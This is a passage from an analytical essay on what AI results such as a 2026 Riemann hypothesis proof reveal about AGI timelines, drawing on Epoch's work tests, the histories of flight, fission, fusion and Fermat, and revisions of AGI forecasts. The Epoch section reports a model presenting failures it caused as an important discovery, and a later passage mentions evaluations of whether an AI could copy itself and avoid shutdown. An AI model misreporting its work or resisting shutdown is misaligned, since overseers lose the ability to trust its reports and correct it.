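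Mathematicians may learn more from the proof than from the letter. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's developers confirmed it the next day. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

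If mathematicians shorten the proof to thirty pages with one neat idea, the problem was easier than it seemed after 167 years of failure, though finding the idea would still be impressive. If the proof needs most of modern number theory, a method that could combine that much mathematics is much stronger evidence of progress. Alpöge expects "massive" simplification, but he also says the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need.

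De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. Their objection is mainly about what mathematics is for. It bears on how far away AGI is only if AI *can't* explain its results, since human mathematicians are expected to explain theirs.

Even expert inspection can be a poor guide to how soon the next step will come. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had got a better result on a related question. The hypothesis says that certain numbers, called zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve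 math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, a leading expert on prime numbers, also saw no route from the new result to a full proof. The magazine wrote that the problem was no closer to being solved.

Three months later, Claude and Alpöge had solved it using an approach that starts from a different idea. Maynard may have been right about the August techniques, but nobody could infer from the failure of one approach how long it would take to find another.

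### Ordinary work at Epoch

Williams also suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. In that case, AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The October test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In November, Hong reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached about 82 per cent, but still no model met the full standard on any task.

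The models made mistakes of a kind that doesn't come up in proof checking. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but made a chart so crowded that it was hard to follow. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear.

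This is useful evidence because nobody chose the tasks for being impressive. Suppose that after the Riemann proof someone thinks it equally likely that today's methods are strong at intellectual work in general or strong only where answers are easy to check. Suppose also that generally strong methods would have a 20 per cent chance of failing all of Epoch's tasks, and narrower methods a 70 per cent chance. The failures then lower the probability that today's methods are generally strong from 50 to 22 per cent.

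However, Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops the tasks that AI passes, it's less surprising that AI fails all the rest. With failure rates of 60 and 80 per cent instead, the chance of a general method falls only to 43 per cent. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a small sample of the world's work.

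AI has improved rapidly on a broader sample of tasks, though it still fails at most of them. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields that clients had paid people to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The projects come from too many fields for one hidden shortcut to explain the rise.

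Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called the same model "almost" AGI. He used AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which is easier to reach than the endpoint used here. He thought the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they no longer came from simple errors.

### When a success tells people most

A success is most informative about AGI when the same system can do many other things and its makers did little to prepare it for this one. People need to know about both, because a system can meet one condition without the other. Astra is a very general model, but a company could still spend months training it for a single famous test. AlphaEvolve had hardly any mathematics built in for particular problems, but somebody had to write a scoring program for each.

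People also need to say beforehand what a success would mean. Otherwise someone who believes in the method can always credit the method afterwards, and a sceptic can always decide that the task was easy. Hofstadter's guess about chess was useful because it could be proved wrong, and he had to give it up when a program that couldn't talk about poetry beat Kasparov. Chollet did better by predicting, on the day he praised o3, how badly it would do on a test it hadn't seen.

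Many people had called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign, but few had said what AI should be able to do a year or two later. Yudkowsky has now given a partial answer, because if the methods carry over to everything with a definite test, AI should soon invent training methods that clearly beat the best human ones. Epoch's tests in October found nothing like that. But he expects such methods in the "unpredictably immediate future", so another year without them would be only weak evidence against him.

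## What happened in flight, fission, fusion and mathematics

AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so nobody can yet check today's guesses about how many breakthroughs it needs. In older fields, we can compare what people expected with what happened. Two of Yudkowsky's examples are the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor, and the original records only partly support him.

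### Flight

By the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright had come up with one of their best ideas, which was to balance a glider by twisting its wings instead of shifting the pilot's weight. But that year's glider lifted far less than they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the wrong way. Speaking in Paris seven years later, in November 1908, Wilbur confessed to having told Orville in 1901 "that man would not fly for fifty years" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). On another occasion he remembered saying that it would not happen in the brothers' lifetime. The fifty-year figure probably reflected his mood, and he never explained how he got it.

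The brothers lacked reliable data. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall starting with complete faith in the published tables of air pressure and concluding that everyone who used them was "simply groping in the dark". That winter they built a small wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. Contrary to all earlier measurements, they found that a flat square plate met more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45. They checked this with a weather vane made of two plates. If they were right, the vane would settle to one side instead of pointing straight into the wind, and it did.

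The Wright brothers' next glider made nearly 1,000 flights in the autumn of 1902. They could now calculate how much power a machine of a given weight would need, and thought they only had to add an engine and propellers. They had the engine running on a test stand within six weeks. They had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from ship engineers, but found there wasn't one and spent several months working one out themselves. They flew on 17 December 1903, 28 months after the discouraging summer of 1901. Even then the machine sometimes tipped over in turns, a problem they did not fully solve until September 1905.

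Wilbur made his forecast just after learning that the tables were wrong. That discovery added to the list of missing things and raised his estimate of how far off flight was, but it also brought flight closer by leading the brothers to their wind tunnel tests. After those tests they had a fairly good list of what remained, though it left out the propeller theory and the trouble with turns.

### Fission before the measurements

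In 1932 two physicists in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge split atomic nuclei with a beam of protons. The next year Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in such processes "was talking moonshine", according to a *Times* report quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He was right about proton beams, which use far more energy than they release. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out that he also limited the claim to "our present knowledge". The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and made this famously bad forecast to hide his real view, because he feared a terrible new weapon.

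A nuclear chain reaction, in which each split nucleus splits others, was missing one discovery. It needed an element whose nuclei release more than one neutron when a neutron hits them. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in the autumn of 1933, patented it and spent years looking for the element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the reaction work. Two days earlier, the chemist Otto Hahn had written from Berlin to his colleague Lise Meitner about a strange result with uranium, which turned out to be fission. Szilard heard about fission in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

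Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure comes from reminiscences that Szilard recorded many years later, which appear in *The Intellectual Migration*. In his account, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", and Fermi answered, "Well, 10 per cent."

The 10 per cent figure is right, but it was Fermi's estimate of the chance both that fission releases neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Nobody had yet looked for the neutrons. If he gave them a 30 per cent chance, and a chain reaction a one-in-three chance once they were found, the overall chance would be 10 per cent, rising to 33 per cent as soon as somebody detected them. Szilard also thought Fermi considered it prudent to play the possibility down. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It,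 retells the exchange as if Rabi had asked only about chain reactions.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group saw them too. Szilard and Fermi then believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, showed them that they had misread their experiment. By July Szilard was considering graphite, a form of carbon, instead of water.

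Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, a document from the time, records Fermi's later odds. In May 1941 he gave uranium and carbon "an even chance of success". That combination worked a year and a half later, although the committee had thought two other methods more hopeful. Yudkowsky, who had lost the citation, also recalled that Fermi said in about 1940 that nuclear power would be fifty years off if it was possible at all. If Fermi did say so, he changed his mind within about a year.

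### A number that had to reach one

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, explains that everything depended on one quantity, the multiplication factor *k*:

*k* = new neutrons from fission / neutrons at the start

The reaction keeps going only if *k* is at least 1.

In 1941 Fermi's group found a way to measure *k* without a working reactor. They put a source of neutrons at the bottom of a stack of graphite and uranium oxide, and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. They used this to calculate *k* for an infinitely large stack, from which no neutrons could escape. That autumn they got about 0.87, so 100 neutrons would dwindle to about 25 after ten rounds.

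The oxide contained 2 to 5 per cent impurities, which absorbed neutrons. Smyth reports that with purer oxide *k* reached about 0.98 in May 1942 and 1.007 in July. Even that was barely enough, because a real stack loses neutrons through its sides. The width a reactor needs is roughly proportional to 1/√(*k* − 1), so a reactor with a *k* of 1.007 would have to be about 2.4 times as wide as one with a *k* of 1.04, and would use about 14 times as much material. The first reactor, which ran on 2 December 1942, had values of 1.03 to 1.07 in its main sections, according to Smyth.

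From the autumn of 1941, then, insiders knew how far they were from the threshold and knew several ways to get closer. They did not need another idea as big as fission, though they could not be sure of that at the time. Everyone agreed that purer materials would raise *k*, but nobody was certain that it would pass 1. Nor could they use *k* to predict the date, which also depended on the supply of materials. Smyth writes that the group could have tried to build a reactor almost nine months earlier if it had had enough graphite and uranium.

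Still, insiders forecast the dates rather well. The earliest forecast below is from Compton's report. The British forecast is in the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*. The forecasts by Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, are in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* and another Department of Energy history.

| When | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | Chain reaction perhaps within 18 months | 18½ months |
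| May 1941 | Compton's committee | Bombs hardly before 1945 | First test in July 1945 |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee | A bomb in about two years | Four years |
| March 1942 | Bush | A bomb possible in 1944 | Too early |
| December 1942 | Bush | Bombs possible in the first half of 1945, unlikely earlier | Two weeks late |

None of these forecasts was too late, and one of the best was made four years ahead, when Yudkowsky thinks people can usually manage only a year or two. Some luck was involved, since Compton's committee discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons and the bomb that worked used fast ones. Atomic Archive takes the committee's focus on slow neutrons as a sign of how much science was still to be done. The forecasts were also secret, so the public could not learn from them, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that arrival depends on what the best-informed people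 know.

### Fusion

Fusion researchers have had a target since 1955, when the British engineer John Lawson calculated the conditions for getting useful energy from fusing light nuclei. The fuel has to be hot enough, and the product of its density and the time it holds its heat has to be large enough. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compare decades of experiments with these criteria. They say the criteria are only one of many equally important factors in whether fusion becomes a commercial source of energy.

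The dates for fusion slipped anyway. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. A 1980 US law set the goal of a demonstration plant by the turn of the century, but Congress never provided enough money to meet it. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, aimed to reach ignition by 2012 but took ten years longer because its simulations had been too optimistic. ITER, an international reactor in France, was due to start in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034.

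Lack of money explains part of this. Fusion researchers also had a number to raise but no dependable way to raise it. Fermi's group knew that purer graphite would increase *k* and could work out roughly by how much. But in fusion, the hot fuel kept escaping or cooling in ways that researchers hadn't predicted, and they needed new ideas to hold it. In 1997, a reactor called JET set the record for energy gain in a tokamak, the standard doughnut-shaped design. The record still stood in August 2025, when Wurzel and Hsu updated the figures in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

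A single score can also mislead. Physicists often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get one number, the triple product. The MagLIF experiment has reached the value at which a tokamak would break even, but its fuel was only about an eighth as hot as that comparison assumes. Extra density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for a lack of heat.

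On 5 December 2022 the California lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet, which released 3.15, a gain of 1.5. Physicists had worked for decades to reach the threshold of releasing more energy than the lasers delivered. By April 2025 the record gain was 4.13. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the energy released was only about 1 per cent of the electricity used in the 2022 experiment, and about 3 per cent in the 2025 record. A power station would have to fire about ten times a second, whereas the facility fires about once a day.

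Even the date of ignition depends on the definition. Wurzel and Hsu say that a shot in August 2021 met one physical definition, 16 months before the facility met the official one. The triple product stopped being useful at that point, because the burning fuel in the best shots now blows itself apart sooner, which lowers their score. They suggest that gain measured from the wall plug could be the next measure to track.

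### Fermat's Last Theorem

In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. For three centuries nobody could say what a general proof would need. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any solution could be turned into an equation that would violate the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. The conjecture links certain cubic equations, called elliptic curves, to highly symmetrical functions called modular forms. Frey could not fully prove this, but Ken Ribet did in 1986, which meant that a proof of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's claim.

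Ribet's result is the clearest case of a breakthrough that showed what remained. Many experts still thought the goal was out of reach because they saw no way to prove the conjecture. John Coates, who had supervised Andrew Wiles's doctorate, later admitted that he had not expected to see a proof in his lifetime. Wiles started work on the conjecture as soon as he heard of Ribet's result. In June 1993 he announced a proof that he believed was complete, but it had a gap that took one more idea to fill. He and Richard Taylor repaired it in September 1994.

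Ribet's theorem showed that proving the modularity conjecture would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it didn't show how hard the conjecture would be to prove. Someone counting the remaining breakthroughs in 1986 could have said one or five. Wiles needed several new ideas, and he proved the conjecture only for the class of curves that Fermat's theorem required. Other mathematicians proved the rest in 1999.

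A reduction can even identify a step that turns out to be unnecessary. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result without assuming the hypothesis.

The research group AI Impacts collected the dates of mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that an open conjecture seemed to have a roughly even chance of being solved within the next century, regardless of how long it had already been open. The sample is biased because people tend to remember conjectures that lasted, and it predates the AI proofs of 2026.

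### Does AI have a threshold or a reduction?

In these cases, people learned what remained to be done when they could measure a number with a known target, as with *k*, or when somebody proved that one result would be enough, as Ribet did. The number was much more useful when they also knew how to raise it. Neither the number nor the proof let them predict when they would succeed, though Fermi's colleagues came close.

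AI has many measures of progress, including the loss that scaling laws predict, but nobody knows what loss AGI requires, or whether any loss would be low enough. Overall AI scores may also share a weakness of fusion's triple product, which can be high even when the temperature is too low. An AI could likewise score well overall but lack an ability that strength elsewhere can't replace.

One quantity in AI does have a known critical value. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, the pace of progress would depend on *r*, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last if *r* were above 1, and more time if it were below 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software and got values on both sides of 1. This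 is the closest thing AI has to *k*, though the estimates are much less precise. But *r* describes what happens once AI can do all the research, so it can't show how many ideas are needed to get there.

AI researchers have also looked for something like a reduction. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for solving any one of thousands of hard problems, called NP-complete problems, would give a fast method for solving them all. By analogy, AI researchers in the 1980s began to call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would mean solving AI as a whole. Translation was a popular candidate, but nobody proved the equivalence, and good machine translation arrived years before anyone at a leading laboratory was claiming AGI.

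Automating AI research is now the most serious candidate because, as Demski argued, an AI that could do such research might find whatever else was missing. Much like Frey's link before Ribet proved it, this one is plausible but not established. It may be harder to establish than Frey's because AGI, unlike Fermat's theorem, has no exact statement. Even if the link holds, automating AI research could require several breakthroughs, as proving Taniyama–Shimura did.

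### Why people tell these stories

People remember Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years and Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because they turned out to be so wrong. Hardly anyone repeats Compton's estimate of eighteen months. If only 30 of 1,000 expert forecasts were absurdly pessimistic, a writer could still fill a chapter with them. Someone who wanted to show that experts are too optimistic could do the same with forecasts about fusion.

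The Wright brothers wrote that by 1900 the public classed people working on flight with inventors of perpetual motion. The public was wrong about flight but right about perpetual motion, and people rarely cite the correct judgment as a successful forecast. Flight, fission and Fermat's Last Theorem also all ended in success, so they can't show how often a field that seemed close to a breakthrough stayed stuck.

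Systematic studies avoid some of this by scoring whole sets of forecasts. In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of 100 innovations that, in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely. Judges thought that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications had come true by the end of the century, compared with fewer than half in other fields. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a larger collection of forecasts and found that forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too early as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while forecasts made with quantitative methods were the most accurate about timing.

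That is evidence against concluding from the Wright and Rutherford stories that experts are generally too pessimistic. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because many of the forecasts were about improvements to existing things. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the research on long-range forecasts and found that it supported few firm conclusions, because most old forecasts were too vague to score or didn't include probabilities.

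These studies scored forecasts of whether and when a technology would arrive, not forecasts of how many discoveries were still missing. Forecasts of that number are rare. Russell's forecast of four breakthroughs and Yudkowsky's of "zero to two" are among the few that somebody could check.

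## How AI forecasts changed after earlier breakthroughs

Few people have forecast how many more breakthroughs AI needs, but thousands have forecast when AGI will arrive, some of them several times. Their revisions allow an indirect test of whether people learn from a breakthrough how much is left to do. If they do, their forecasts should become more precise after one, and people who disagreed should move closer together. Otherwise, the predicted dates may still change, but the forecasts should stay as vague and as far apart as before.

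### How to measure a vague forecast

A forecast can look more precise merely because its dates have moved closer. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years and a 90 per cent chance within 100. After a breakthrough, they halve both figures, to two and a half years and 50. The gap between the dates has shrunk from 95 years to 47.5, but only because everything is now twice as near. A fairer measure is

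relative width = years to the 90 per cent date / years to the 10 per cent date

which is 20 both before and after. If the forecaster had kept the early date at five years and moved the late one from 100 years to 20, the relative width would have fallen to 4.

Many forecasters publish other percentages, so the table gives several ratios for three imaginary forecasters. The first knows that exactly five breakthroughs remain and how often they arrive on average. The second knows only a constant hazard rate. The third relies on Lindy's law.

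| What the forecaster relies on | 90% date ÷ 10% date | 75% ÷ 25% | 50% ÷ 10% | 50% ÷ 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five breakthroughs, known rate | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Constant hazard rate | 22 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Lindy's law | 81 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

These ratios are the same whether the forecaster expects AGI in ten years or a hundred. A narrow forecast suggests that the forecaster claims to know both the number of breakthroughs and their pace, while a wide one could come from uncertainty about either. The ratio is also unstable when the early date is close, because a change of a few months can double it.

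### Published researchers

In 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within about 45 years, or five times as long. That ratio is a little below the 6.6 implied by a constant hazard rate and far above the 1.9 expected from someone who knows that five breakthroughs remain.

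The transformer and GPT-3 both appeared between 2016 and 2022, yet in the 2022 survey the 50 per cent date was still about 2060. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the latest large one according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The 10 per cent date was 2027. Since 2016, the wait until the 10 per cent date had fallen from 9 years to 4, and the wait until the 50 per cent date from 45 years to 24. Researchers now thought AGI was much nearer, but their combined forecast was no more precise, since the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one had risen slightly, from 5 to 6.

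The forecasters moved most of their dates earlier, and their short-term answers suggest they did so because they had learned that their predictions were too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they changed that to 2025, even though AI could arguably already do it.

But their answers didn't become much more consistent. In 2016 they predicted that every occupation would be automated 77 years after AI could do every task, the gap that Yudkowsky took as a sign of guesswork. In 2023 they predicted 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. If Yudkowsky was right, seven years of breakthroughs had barely reduced the guesswork.

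A combined forecast can also be wide because it averages forecasts from people who are each fairly sure of different dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, attributes about half the variation in the survey's forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. If the experts stopped disagreeing but each stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would fall by only 29 per cent. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers weren't careless.

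### Forecasting platforms and panels

Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when an AI will meet four conditions, one of which requires a robot. As recently as 2020, the median predicted date was 50 years away. Part of the drop in the predicted wait since then came in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, when several laboratories announced new models within weeks of each other. By January 2025, forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that an AI would meet the conditions by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031.

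Both dates then slipped by two years during 2025, the first full year of reasoning models, and stood at 2029 and 2033 in February 2026. The wait until the later date went from 3 times the wait until the earlier one to 2.3 times. That is slightly more precise, but the dates are whole years, and rounding alone could produce a change of that size. 80,000 Hours adds that the definition is too strict in one way and too lax in another, because an AI could lack the robot skills and still do most remote jobs, or meet all four conditions and still be unable to manage a long project.

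Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters, revised its forecasts faster. In September 2022, it gave AGI a 32 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28 per cent. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in tournaments on world politics, expected AGI much later. In 2022, a group of 33 gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2048.

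The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey, from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The survey asked when most of the panel would say that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

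Someone with no idea how many breakthroughs remained would give dates close to those three. A constant hazard rate of about 2.2 per cent a year also gives an 80 per cent chance by 2100, with corresponding dates of about 2037, 2050 and 2068. The experts' forecast is slightly narrower. They may have had detailed reasons for their answers, but after the transformer, ChatGPT and reasoning models, the typical forecast still had nearly the same shape as one that gives advanced AI the same chance each year until it arrives.

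In the same survey, people's long-range views changed little over a busy year. In the summer of 2025, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Nine months later, the average among experts who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Across the panel, 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

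### Three people who changed their minds

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers would match the human brain around 2010. In 1999 he gave 2040 as the date for a more demanding goal. The wait he predicted had grown from 22 years to 41 over a decade in which AI had no breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, though part of the increase came from the harder goal.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast moved the other way. In 2020 she gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2036 and 50 per cent by about 2050. Two years later she gave 15 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. The waits until those dates fell from 16 and 30 years to 8 and 18, so the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter rose from 1.9 to about 2.3. She said deep learning had kept improving with scale as she expected. She had also lowered her bar for transformative AI, because she said AI that automated research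 would be enough to transform the world.

Hassabis is the most useful case because he has discussed both when AGI might arrive and how many breakthroughs it still needs. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years and thought one or two big breakthroughs were missing. Elsewhere that year he gave three to five years, and in October two to three. If these ranges roughly reflect his uncertainty, he became more precise as well as more optimistic, because the upper end fell from twice the lower end to one and a half times.

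But his new date could equally well mean that he expected breakthroughs to come faster or that he thought fewer were missing. In January, the middle of his ranges implied one breakthrough about every five years. If he still thought in October that one or two were missing, he must have expected them to come about three times as fast, or one every 20 months. If he thought the pace hadn't changed, he must have expected to need only half a breakthrough, which would mean an even chance that none was missing.

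### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed record comes from two forecasters who published their dates and usually their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario and is also a leader of the forecasting group Samotsvety. Both now use AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than usual. The table takes most of its dates from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last column divides Lifland's expected wait for AGI by Kokotajlo's.

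| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 4.9 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 4.1 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | 2.3 |

The two men's forecasts did converge, and this is the best evidence in the record that forecasters agree more as AI advances. The ratio between their forecasts hardly changed when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. It halved between January 2024 and April 2025, when reasoning models appeared. But the two men were also writing *AI 2027* together and building a shared model during that period, which may explain some of the convergence.

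Their reasons for each move were mostly about speed:

| When | Who | Change in median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | 10 years earlier | AI did far better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 3 years earlier | Early results from the shared model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 1 year later | The "benchmarks plus gaps" argument |
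| July 2025 | Lifland | 2 years later | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2 years later | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 |

None of the forecasters in this table changed a date because a discovery had reduced the number of ideas still needed. Lifland changed his in July 2025 partly because of corrections to a forecasting model, and again that November because of a new model rather than news about AI. Kokotajlo also suspected that his intuitions had shifted because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to be slowing down. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again used the pace of progress in coding as its main evidence.

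Lifland's forecasts also stayed very wide. At the end of 2025, he gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. The wait until his 90 per cent date is about 39 times the wait until his 10 per cent date, a ratio between those implied by a constant hazard rate and by Lindy's law. He used a detailed model and had more data than almost any other forecaster, and he added some of the width himself to allow for mistakes in the model.

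The most recent revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as before.

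The new forecasts are closer when compared by date than by the ratio of their waiting times. The simple methods and the adjusted model in the update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a span of less than a year and a half, but the longest wait is still about six times the shortest. The forecasters gave probabilities of 35 to 65 per cent that AGI, by their demanding definition, would arrive before 2028. Assuming constant hazard rates, these imply median waits of about 22 and nine months, a ratio of 2.4, which is no smaller than the ratio between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts in January.

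### Disagreement over the same evidence

Forecasters disagree partly because they use different definitions, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that much of the disagreement remains when they share the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

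In a November 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, each estimated when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, although all three knew the field well and ChatGPT had been out for a year.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests one way that AGI forecasts can stay the same despite strong benchmark results. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, who include Erdil. A year of excellent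 benchmark results would match what both sides expected, so neither would have to change its AGI forecast.

Sometimes forecasters can't name the source of their disagreement. An AI Futures Project comparison of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views lists several differences in their models' settings. Outside the models, the biggest reason they expected full automation of coding at different times was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents were heading.

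### What forecasters expect to learn

Forecasters can also say in advance which events would change their minds. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. One group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave 0.12 per cent. The groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

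Participants expected the answer to close the gap between their forecasts by about one percentage point out of 20, or 5 per cent. If ten such answers each closed 5 per cent of whatever gap was left, about 60 per cent of the original gap would remain. The 5 per cent figure is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more of the gap. The study was also about catastrophe, and people might learn faster about when advanced AI will arrive. Still, the participants themselves had picked these questions as the most informative.

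The questions people usually follow may be much less informative. In a related study from the same year, the Institute interviewed 24 experts and forecasters to find events that would change views about AI risk. Superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each. Among questions drawn from the interviews that would have an answer by 2030, the average one was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

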